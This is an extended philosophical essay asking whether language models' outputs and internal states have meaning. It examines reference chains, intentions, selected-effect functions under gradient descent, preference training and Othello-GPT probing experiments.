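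Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the related view that language models transmit content as printing presses do. They argue that even newly composed text can inherit its meaning from what people wrote, but they think the view has trouble with novel reference. Suppose you describe a comet to a chatbot and the chatbot makes up a name for it. No earlier speaker used that name for that comet. Either you fixed the reference by accepting the name, or the chatbot fixed it, which a printing press can't do.

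### Whether a model needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have no meaning on a given occasion unless whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In their main example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but they argue that what Sita said is false because she meant the animal. They then extend the argument from ambiguous words to all words, because a speaker's intentions are needed even to settle which version of a language she is using. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English.

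They accept that these intentions can be implicit. Sita has a concept of the animal, and this concept causes her to say "bat". But they argue that models have nothing comparable, for several reasons:

- A model processes tokens, which often don't correspond to meaningful units of language.
- It encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- Developers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as standing for words.
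- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so if a model has any implicit intentions, they concern tokens.

They say that if a model's outputs seem meaningful, it is because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had produced them. We can learn truths this way, just as we could by reading the ants' tracks.

The point about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. Later layers combine each token's numbers with those of the surrounding tokens, so the numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves soon differ from those in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could correctly reply that different numbers needn't be about different things, but then we need a theory of what internal states are about before we can decide whether a model has implicit intentions.

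Their first premise is also too strong. Sita's intention selects one of two meanings that "bat" already has. It doesn't follow that a word with only one established use means nothing unless someone intends it to. Green discusses the name "Aristotle", which in training text may refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. The rest of a model's sentence will often show which man the name refers to, though sometimes there may be no answer. So a lack of intentions could make some of a model's words ambiguous without making all of them meaningless.

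### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the debate's assumption that words themselves refer. As internalists about language, they hold that people refer to things by using words. On their view, Luke's message seems to be about Peano because of how the reader's mind interprets it. They also ask what chains for "democracy" or "love" could lead back to, and what place a language model could refer to by "here".

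They do see a problem with denying that a model's words refer. If "Peano" in a chatbot's biography refers to nobody, we can't say that the biography gets Peano's life wrong. They suggest that the text can still be about Peano, in the sense that it has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. This lets us check the biography for errors, but it makes the text's origin irrelevant, because we can also ask what the ants' tracks would be about if a person had written them.

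Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant tracks that happened to spell out English sentences. They think its fluency would obviously have no philosophical importance. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that the model's words would refer to nothing. Their theory also distinguishes this model from one trained on Wikipedia, because people wrote Wikipedia.

### From output words to internal states

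A library book can refer to Peano although nothing in it thinks about him. Similarly, the word "Peano" in a model's output could refer to him even if the activations that produced it were about nothing, or only about patterns in text. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, Green, Wheeler and Grindrod argue about words, and their arguments don't establish that any internal state has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière do ask about internal states. So do Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that a model's internal lists of numbers carry information about what words refer to.

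An earlier proposal by Evans comes closer to giving internal states content. Names can change their reference without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood and applied it to the island. To account for such cases, Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island. Koch suggests that in a language model, the corresponding information is data about which words occur around a name. Cappelen and Dever similarly propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of information it received in training. If Peano is the main source of what a model has stored in connection with his name, that information may be about him.

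Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that most effects don't represent their causes. The model's activations also have causes other than Peano, including the people who wrote about him, the websites that published their work and the program that split it into tokens. We can single out Peano as the referent of the word "Peano" because people were already using it for him, but nobody was already using the activations to refer to anything, so they have no earlier reference to inherit. Luke, by contrast, can form a belief about Peano once he has read the name. But he could already think about people before he read it, and whether a language model has any such thoughts is the point in dispute.

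### The same words with no speaker behind them

Suppose the swamp model produces the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Nobody's use of "Peano" helped form its weights, so on Kripke's account the name refers to nobody and the sentence, like the ants' tracks, is neither true nor false. Wheeler draws this conclusion, comparing an accidental duplicate of a language model to Swampman and denying that it would state any truths. It is less clear what Green's account implies. Unlike dust, a swamp model is as sensitive to grammar as a trained model is. If that sensitivity were enough, its words would have their usual meanings. But Green describes a machine "designed to convey information", and nobody designed the swamp model.

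If the owner types in "Who was Peano?", however, the name in the prompt comes from a human speaker and has a history that goes back to Peano. Koch allows that a chatbot could pick up a name's reference from a message, although the effect would normally last only for that conversation. If reliably continuing the user's use of the name is enough, then "Peano" in the swamp model's answer refers to Peano. But if the answer is "Peano was a mathematician", the word "mathematician" has no link to any speaker, because it was not in the prompt. The sentence would contain a name that refers and a description that means nothing, so it still couldn't be true or false. If the owner first pasted in an encyclopedia article about Peano, the model could take most of its words from there.

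The frozen swamp translator has no stabilised function on Shea's theory, but on the chain theory a name it copies from a French letter could refer immediately. The English words around that name would still have no connection to any English speaker.

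## Whether gradient descent is the right kind of history

The chain theory may explain how a model's words refer, but it leaves open whether the model's internal states have content. On most historical theories, internal states get their content from functions that come from selection or learning. Calling gradient descent learning doesn't show that it gives a network's states such functions, so we need to compare what it does with what the theories require.

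### What selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. As Garson explains in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), if zebras' stripes spread by natural selection because they deterred biting flies, then deterring flies is the stripes' selected-effect function.

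Gradient descent has something like inheritance, because each update usually changes the weights only slightly and the new network closely resembles the old one. It also has a kind of variation, because the weights start at random values and each update depends on which training examples the program happens to draw. But this variation occurs within one network over time, not among competing networks. Developers often train several networks with different settings and keep the best, which is selection among whole networks, but gradient descent doesn't require this.

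Differential retention is the hardest condition for gradient descent to meet. In natural selection, a variant appears, does well or badly, and spreads or disappears as a result. In gradient descent, the program calculates which small change should lower the loss, then makes that change without trying any others or checking the result. Suppose the loss is the square of a single weight, and the weight is 1. The gradient is 2, so with a learning rate of 1.1 the new weight is 1 − 1.1 × 2 = −1.2, and the loss rises from 1 to 1.44. Trial and error would reject this change, but plain gradient descent keeps it and calculates the next step from there.

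Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics. They describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which weight configurations that reduce error are more likely to persist. They accept that mutations are random while training steers the weights towards lower loss, and call this the crucial disanalogy. But they argue that both processes optimise something, which gives us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

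Goldstein and Levinstein are right that variation needn't be blind. If zebras' mutations had somehow tended to produce useful stripes, the stripes would still have spread because they deterred flies, and deterring flies would still be their function. But this example changes only how the variants arise, and the stripes' effects still explain why zebras kept them. A goal alone doesn't provide that explanation. An architect also has a goal, but the parts of her bridge get their functions from her plans, not from selection. Goldstein and Levinstein need to show that a network's weights have their present values because of what the network did during training.

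### Selection in a single system

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, describes a kind of selection that doesn't need a population. Arthur wants to explain how things that don't reproduce, such as ecosystems, could become well adapted. On this account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

1. **Variation:** its features vary randomly over time.
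2. **Differential persistence:** some of its states last longer than others.
3. **Memory:** the current state is about as persistent as recent ones were.

A system tends to end up in persistent states because it soon leaves the others. Arthur shows that Lewontin's conditions are a special case of this, in which the system is a population and its state is its mix of traits.

An example that Arthur adapts from the biologist Richard Dawkins and from Neander shows how much memory speeds up a search. A lock has 23 wheels, each with the letters A to Z, and opens when they spell METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. If we spin all the wheels every time, each try has a 1 in 26^23 chance of success, or about 1 in 3.5 × 10^32. At one try a second, success would take about 10^25 years on average. Now suppose that each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter. The search is slowest if we have to find the letters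 in order from left to right. Each letter then takes about 26 tries on average, so the whole phrase takes about 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or ten minutes. If the wheels can settle in any order, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half.

There is only one lock, and nobody copies it. Arthur argues that we can still call this selection, just as we can select a dish from a single menu. The blind search differs because each try starts afresh, so it lacks memory and isn't cumulative, even though it has variation and the right phrase would persist.

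Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection. This method calculates each gradient from a random sample of the training data, so the weights vary partly at random. The gradient shrinks as the weights approach their best settings, so they change more slowly. A low learning rate provides the memory. Arthur admits that the gradient biases the variation, but sees little harm in counting biased searches as cumulative selection. Animal breeders also control how offspring vary, and breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions.

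The comparison with breeding doesn't remove the difficulty, because breeders choose among animals that already exist, and an animal's actual traits affect whether it has offspring. Persistence is also an imperfect sign of success in a network. Where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, the gradient is close to zero even if the loss is high, so a bad state can last a long time.

A jagged pebble on a beach shows more generally why cumulative selection isn't enough for functions. Waves knock bits off it at random, jagged shapes change faster than round ones, and each shape resembles the one before. The pebble seems to meet all three of Arthur's conditions, and it tends to become round. But its roundness doesn't have the function of resisting waves, and if the pebble cracks, it hasn't malfunctioned. So a process can be cumulative selection without setting any standard of error.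 This isn't an objection to Arthur's own project, which is to explain how well-adapted states arise.

### Functions without copying

Garson wants to extend selected-effect functions to things that don't reproduce, and rocks have been a problem for his proposal too. We accept selected-effect functions because they explain why a trait is there, how it can malfunction, and how its function differs from a lucky accident. Garson argues that requiring reproduction is arbitrary, because we can explain all this equally well when one thing merely outlasts another because of what it does. On his theory, a trait's function is the effect that made it spread more, or last longer, than its rivals in a population.

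Garson's main example is synapse selection, in which connections between cells compete. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does, because the others have lost the competition and withdrawn. Researchers inferred a similar competition in the brain from experiments on kittens. When they covered one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens that could see with neither eye did not lose the cells that responded to both. According to Garson, a connection that survives such competition gets the function of doing whatever made it survive.

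But Garson doesn't think every useful change in a connection creates a function. According to Hebb's rule, a connection between two cells grows stronger when one often activates the other. Garson says this rule alone may amplify existing functions but creates no new ones, because nothing competes. The same appears to be true of a network's weights, since gradient descent can strengthen one weight without weakening another and doesn't usually eliminate any.

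Garson requires competition, or at least interaction, to rule out cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness is there to resist erosion. Garson first replied that scattered rocks don't affect one another's survival and so don't form a population. Critics then imagined the rocks in a tumbler, where they grind against each other. In a 2024 revision, Garson answers that the members of a population must be of the same type and must help or hinder each other by using a common resource. Rocks in a tumbler don't qualify, because they damage each other without competing for anything.

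This version might apply to weights, because they share something they can use up, the error. Suppose a network's output is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are weights that start at 0, and the right output is 1. Gradient descent raises *a* twice as fast as *b*, because *a* has twice the effect on the output. When *a* reaches 0.4 and *b* reaches 0.2, the output is right and both stop growing. If *a* had been fixed at 0, *b* would have grown to 1. So *a* has used up most of the error that would have driven *b*. This is competition of a sort, but *b* has only grown less than it might have, whereas the losing nerve connections disappear. It is therefore doubtful that Garson's theory covers this case.

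Another way to explain how weights get functions avoids the question of competition. The philosopher Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, points out that Millikan's theory already gives functions to surviving synapses. Evolution gave the brain a mechanism for pruning connections, and the connections inherit functions from that mechanism, as the octopus's new skin pattern does. Garson finds this needlessly indirect. But it suits neural networks well, because the training program has a function that the weights could inherit. Engineers wrote the program to lower the loss, and they keep copying gradient descent from project to project because it works.

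That history of copying matters because functions that came only from an engineer's plans would be like the tachometer's. Garson notes that people can take part in a selection process, as when they choose which artefacts to keep, without the resulting functions depending on anyone's present thoughts. If engineers have repeatedly selected gradient descent because it produces networks with low loss, then the weights it produces may have functions that no longer depend on anyone's intentions.

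### Recruitment by error correction

Dretske's theory may require less than selection among rivals. The rat's internal state C came to control the bar press because it indicated the light, and gradient descent can bring about the same kind of change. Suppose a small network has a state C that is 1 when a light is on and 0 when it is off, and a state N that switches between 1 and 0 at random. The network calculates

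output = *c* × C + *n* × N

and the right output is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The weights *c* and *n* start at 0. If the loss is half the square of the error, gradient descent updates *c* by the rule

new *c* = old *c* + learning rate × (right output − output) × C

and updates *n* by the same rule with N in place of C.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and N inactive, *c* rises to 0.1 the first time the light is on, then to 0.19 and 0.271, and reaches about 0.88 after 20 such steps. The weight *n* rises when N happens to be active with the light on, but falls again when N is active in the dark, so it ends up near 0. C gains control of the output because only C indicated the light. If a faulty sensor later activates C in the dark, the output will be wrong by the standard that training used.

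The program never compared rival networks, but C's past relation to the light still explains why C now controls the output. That is the explanation Dretske wanted, and it also distinguishes the network from the pebble, whose roundness never came to control anything by indicating something else. So the steering in gradient descent isn't a reason to deny that it can recruit states, because the correction depends on what the network actually output and whether C was active.

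The network still differs from the rat in one respect. The rat acted and then got food or didn't, while the training program gave the network the right answer. A theorist who thinks only rewards can create functions will therefore reject this example. Ryder wouldn't, since he holds that animals acquire representations just by observing.

Post-training is closer to the rat's situation. The model's responses to a prompt vary partly by chance, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is trial and error, which Garson accepts as a source of functions because it retains some behavioural dispositions in preference to others. The dispositions also compete, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so when some rise, others must fall. Post-training therefore fits theories that require selection more easily than pre-training does, although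 both use gradients.

### What has the function

If training creates functions, we still have to say what has them. A single weight is a poor candidate because its effects depend on all the others. The whole model is a better candidate because the loss measures its output. But knowing that the model has the function of predicting tokens doesn't tell us what any of its internal states are about. For that, we need functions for parts larger than a single weight but smaller than the model, such as the groups of weights and operations that researchers call circuits.

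In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a study that followed some of these parts, called attention heads, through training. Attention heads let a model use information from earlier words when it processes a later one. A model that reads about a "marinated lamb" or a "friendly lamb" needs the adjective to tell whether "lamb" means meat or an animal. In a small language model, two of the four heads in one layer came to link the noun to the adjective at about the time the model began to distinguish such meanings, after it had processed roughly two billion tokens. Disabling heads of this kind made the model do worse than disabling random heads did, but it made no difference early in training, before the ability had appeared.

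This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the ability. A selected-effect function also requires that training built up the heads because of this contribution. Researchers could test this by retraining the model on text in which the adjective never helps to predict later words and seeing whether the heads still develop.

It is also unclear how to describe what these heads do. Trott suggests that heads in the smaller models may perform a simple operation, such as attending to the previous word. In that case, telling meanings apart might be the function of larger circuits that include them. In larger models, several heads did similar work, so disabling any one of them had less effect. The function might then belong to the group, just as two kidneys share a function although a person can live with one.

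Some of what a network does will be a by-product with no function, like the thumping noise of a heart. Suppose an engineer trains a network on images in which one corner pixel is always black, with the value 0. The gradient for each weight attached to that pixel is always 0 because the pixel's value is a factor in it, so under plain gradient descent these weights keep their random starting values. If someone later shows the network an image with a white corner, the weights will affect its output, perhaps in a very regular way. But this effect does not help explain why the weights have the values they do, so it is a by-product, even though the weights stayed unchanged throughout training.

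By-products can be useful, and further training can give them functions. If the engineer now adds images with white corners, and gradient descent adjusts the same weights because of how they affect the answers, those weights can acquire a function. Successive stages of training might also give one circuit conflicting functions. Pre-training could favour a circuit for reproducing a common spelling mistake, and post-training could then favour it for avoiding the mistake. Garson accepts such conflicts in animals. The brain's reward system, for example, might have evolved to make an animal pursue food, but acquired through learning the function of making it pursue cocaine.

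### Guessed, pruned and compiled networks

Researchers have also made working networks without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used a method called guess and check. The program sets all the weights at random and tests whether the network classifies every training image correctly. If it doesn't, the program discards them all and guesses again.

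They tried this with a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, that had more than 10,000 weights. They gave it between 2 and 32 training images from two categories. If a random network's answers were like coin tosses, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses on average, so the method is practical only with very little data. The networks that passed the test classified new images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples.

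Later results were mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, report that Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in these experiments. In Peleg and Hein's own tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, which have many units in each layer. Alexander and colleagues then studied simple networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that as these networks get wider, guess and check eventually does no better on new data than a single unchecked random draw. But they also proved that, under somewhat different assumptions, its performance approaches perfection as the networks get deeper.

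Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, show why guessing can work at all. If a small network can explain the data, then a large network can imitate it in an enormous number of ways. Given enough data, these good settings far outnumber the settings that fit the training examples by luck. Leaving out some smaller factors, Madhow and Wang's upper limit on the error is proportional to

*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*

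where *w* and *d* are the width and depth of the small network, *W* and *D* are those of the large one, and *n* is the number of training examples. If *w* is 10, *d* is 3, *W* is 100 and *D* is 10, the top line is 30,000, so the result promises little unless there are many more than 30,000 examples. It therefore fits with the finding that guessing fails in very wide networks when the data stay the same. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could carry out this kind of guessing in practice.

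A network found by guessing its weights has a history of selection but not of training, since no weight ever changed in response to an error. The program kept this network and discarded the others because it classified the images correctly. That might give the whole network the function of classifying them. It is harder to assign functions to its parts, because the program accepted all the weights together after a single test, including any that were useless. Evolution can separate useful parts from useless ones because the parts vary independently over many generations.

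The guessed network is also very similar to the swamp model. Both got their weights by chance, and the guessed network differs only in having passed a test. If the test gives it functions, a very short history is enough for a network to have them. A theorist who finds this implausible could require cumulative selection, which would explain how the weights arose as well as why someone kept them.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left a network's weights at their random starting values and searched for a good subnetwork. Their method gives each connection a score, and each layer uses only a fixed percentage of its connections, those with the highest scores. Gradient descent adjusts the scores but never the weights. From Wide ResNet-50, a large network with random weights, they extracted a subnetwork that was smaller than ResNet-34,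 a standard trained network, and matched its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

This procedure combines training with selection, and it resembles synapse selection more closely than ordinary gradient descent does. Each layer can hold only a limited number of connections, so a new one can enter only if another drops out. The connections that remain are there because of how they affected the output. There is therefore a good case that they have functions on Garson's theory, although the strength of each connection is an accident.

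Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present *Tracr*, a compiler that translates a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It sets the weights without using data or training. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Given the tokens x, a, x, x, it should produce 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. One layer of the compiled network marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0, and a later layer averages the marks.

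The compiled network's functions come from design. One of its states is supposed to mark an x, and the state would be wrong if damage to a weight made it mark an a. Because a programmer specified this state, we can say what it is for with more confidence than we can for almost any state of a trained network. But that also means its content depends on what someone intended, as the content of the tachometer's needle does.

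The other networks are partly designed too, since people chose the images, the categories and the test. A language model's developers choose its architecture and loss, but they don't specify what each internal state should stand for. If those states have functions of their own, those functions must come mainly from training, and so from whatever the examples and rewards favoured.

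## Whether training gives content about text or about the world

Even if training gives functions to parts of a language model, those functions may concern only text. In pre-training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the next token, so a fact about the world affects the loss only if it affected what somebody wrote. If most writers say astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, gradient descent makes the model more likely to continue sentences that way, and its loss falls even though the claim is false. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that nothing in training pushes a model directly towards representing the world or the truth. A historical theorist might conclude that the model's states have the function of indicating which tokens will follow, and so are about tokens.

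Training a language model to predict text doesn't by itself show that its states are only about text. Natural selection favours a trait only for its effect on reproduction, but historical theories of content don't treat a frog's prey signal as being about offspring. They explain its content by its more specific contribution, which was to help frogs catch flies. A state in a language model could likewise lower the loss by tracking something outside the text. We then need to know whether any states do this, and whether training favoured them because they do.

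### Information that arrives through text

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) argue that some states of language models are about the world. For a state to be about a thing, they argue, it must carry information about that thing through some causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet. People who write about fire have usually dealt with fire, so facts about fire leave traces in the patterns of their text. Word order also carries some information, since narrators tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". A model that learns these patterns acquires states that carry information about the things in the world that shaped the text. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, which they know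 about only from what others have said and written. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in such chains of testimony. They admit that a model differs substantially from people and animals because it depends entirely on these chains.

Some of this information is surprisingly detailed. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes computers use for those colours. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for other colour words. But information and matching structure are both too common to give a state content alone, so the argument has to depend mostly on the second condition.

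### What post-training adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the proximate functions that a model performs in training from its ultimate ones. Producing suitable tokens is a proximate function, but it can serve a task whose success depends on something outside language. Their clearest case is post-training for factual accuracy by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer an annotator preferred. It adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without training a separate reward model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

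1. Annotators prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. "Canberra" is the right answer to a question about Australia's capital because of a fact about Australia.
3. Training therefore favours internal states that help to produce accurate answers, and these states help because they carry information about the world.
4. So these states acquire the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent the world when the information is wrong.

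Suppose that pre-training has left a model with two states. One tracks which city is a country's seat of government, and the other tracks which city's name appears most often near the country's name. For Australia, the first state favours the answer "Canberra" and the second favours "Sydney". If annotators prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", and "Ankara" to "Istanbul" for Turkey, DPO will tend to make the first state influence the answer more and the second influence it less. Training then recruits a state that already existed, as it did with the state C in Dretske's rat.

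Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning, a form of post-training, isn't what made language models so impressive, and that it would be odd for such a "relatively marginal procedure" to determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who quote this objection, reply that content and impressive performance are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states with content, while a complex system might produce impressive output without any. A procedure that adds little to a model's abilities can therefore still introduce a standard of accuracy that depends on the world.

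The comparison with the rat supports this reply, because the rat's training also made only a small change to an animal that could already see and press bars. But the comparison also limits what the argument can establish, because a state that post-training merely leaves alone gains no function from it, like the weights attached to an always-black pixel. Preference data about capital cities could give content to the state that tracks seats of government without giving any to a state that the model uses only when describing medieval ploughs.

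*Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a similar argument that is easier to defend against Grindrod, because it doesn't require fine-tuning, a marginal procedure, to create content from nothing. The paper allows that the states of a pre-trained model may already represent things, but says that truth is not yet part of their standard of correctness. Fine-tuning for truthfulness can add that standard, and the states can then become beliefs.

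### Standards borrowed from raters

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a real selection process but denies that it selects for the right thing. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so it suffers from its own signal's mistakes. In post-training, a rater compares text with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. According to Cojocariu, training therefore selects for text that satisfies people who are in touch with the world, and the model only borrows their connection to it.

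Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, since it stops firing if the fly leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, but no fire controls the model's states as it writes about fire. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon change how they use words such as "outside" and "heavy", because going outside can kill them and everything weighs less. The model goes on suggesting a step outside for some fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' writing.

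The Mars case shows that a model's states can be out of date, which is different from having no content. A settler who woke up confused on her first morning might make the same suggestion, and we would say she had a false belief about what was outside. The demand for present coupling is also too strong, since nothing in ancient Nineveh now controls what a historian thinks about it. Cojocariu could answer that the historian has at least dealt with other cities. That answer relies on a requirement like Davidson's, that all thought rest somewhere on direct contact with things. The definition of a selected-effect function doesn't include this requirement, so Cojocariu would have to add it to teleosemantics and defend it separately.

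The complaint about borrowed standards is harder to answer, but depending on someone else's judgement can't be enough to rule out content. When a child calls a fox a cat and her father corrects her, the correction depends on what he sees and believes, but she may still learn something about foxes. Some training also doesn't use raters. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot-control models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from combinations of images, language and records of movement. They think training preserves some of these models' states because those states help to choose actions that bring about particular outcomes in the world.

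Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think content about the world depends on having a body or a camera. SayCan used a language model to break down spoken instructions into steps for a robot. They conclude that the robot's body added nothing to what the language model's states were about, because the robot's successes and failures never changed the model's weights. They also doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, has states about the things in the pictures, because its training rewarded only correct matches.

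### Learning a board from lists of moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough to give a network content about the world. If tracking what a text describes is the best way to predict the text, gradient descent may favour states that track it. They think this is most plausible where strict rules determine what can come next, as in a board game. Their main evidence comes from a small network called Othello-GPT.

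In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that may be several squares away.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, began as random lists of numbers, so the network had no initial information about which squares were neighbours. The researchers trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's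 top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memory can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, the error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. Their best probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent when applied to an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add them up, misclassified more than 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this failure to the labels. Othello-GPT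 encodes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes trained with labels of that kind classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

Later work supports these results. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needed no labelled boards. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the original probes had an easy task, since much of a position can be worked out from the list of moves by assuming that discs never change colour. The linear probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

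Even a perfect probe would show only a correlation, since the probe itself might compute the board from a record of the moves. To test whether Othello-GPT uses the information, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test with a simpler edit, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer.

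| Edit to the activations | Average errors after the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, giving a board that legal play can't reach | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

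The unreachable boards matter most to the worry that the network's states are only about tokens. No legal list of moves leads to these boards, but the network still predicted the moves that would be legal on them. This is much easier to explain if its states are about squares. For reachable boards, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the list of moves and the rules together determine the position, so a critic could treat the content *D3 is mine* as shorthand for a complicated fact about the tokens so far. *MetaOthello* (2026) also separates moves from boards, by varying the rules so that the same list of moves leads to different positions.

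### From a causal role to a function

The edits show what the network's internal board state does now. As with the attention heads that Trott describes, a selected-effect function also requires that training built up this state because it helped predict moves. There is a good case that it did, since probes recover far less of the board from an untrained network, only the loss on predicted moves shaped the weights, and the trained network's predictions depend on the board state. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) rightly concludes only that the network acquired a representation of the board with a demonstrated role in prediction. It doesn't follow that Othello-GPT could discover the rules of a new game.

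The network uses more than the board state to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, it often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This conflicts with the usual description, given in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict. When few empty squares remain, most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board state still worked in these endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both methods.

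It is also unclear what "the world" is in this case. A program generated the 20 million random games without physical discs, and the only board was whatever record the program kept to choose legal moves. The experiments therefore support the claim that pre-training can produce content about more than tokens, but they offer less support for the claim that it can produce content about fire or Australia. Ordinary text also follows much looser rules than Othello, so Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument from pre-training to certain restricted domains.

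### Two inputs that always agree

Even if training favours a state because of what it tracks, the training data may not settle what that is. Suppose that a small network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and calculates

output = *a* × *x* + *b* × *y*

In every training example, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. The weights *a* and *b* start at 0, the learning rate is 0.25, and the loss is half the square of the error. At the first step, the output is 0 and the error is 1, so each weight rises by 0.25. The output is now 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5, so each weight rises by 0.125 to 0.375. The next step raises both weights to 0.4375, and they continue towards 0.5.

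Training has led the network to produce the right output without favouring either input. If the network is later given a case in which *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, it will produce about 0.5, and its history doesn't determine whether the right output would have been 1 or 0.

The weights can end up unequal. If *a* starts at 0.6 and *b* at 0, the same training moves them towards 0.8 and 0.2, because both weights rise by the same amount at every step and the gap of 0.6 never changes. An engineer who edited the inputs of the finished network would find that *x* had four times as much effect as *y*. This difference comes entirely from the random starting values, so she would be wrong to infer that training had selected the network for tracking *x* rather than *y*. An intervention can therefore reveal a real causal difference where there is no difference in function.

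The result changes when the examples include cases in which *x* and *y* differ. If both weights have reached 0.5 and the next case has an *x* of 1, a *y* of 0 and a right output of 1, the error is 0.5. The weight *a* then rises to 0.625, while *b* stays the same because its input is 0. If *x* is then 0, *y* is 1 and the right output is 0, the network produces 0.5, so *b* falls to 0.375. If the program keeps repeating these two cases, *a* approaches 1 and *b* approaches 0, whatever values they started from. The network now follows *x* because following *x* reduced its errors, and an output of 1 in response to *y* alone would be a mistake by the standard of its training.

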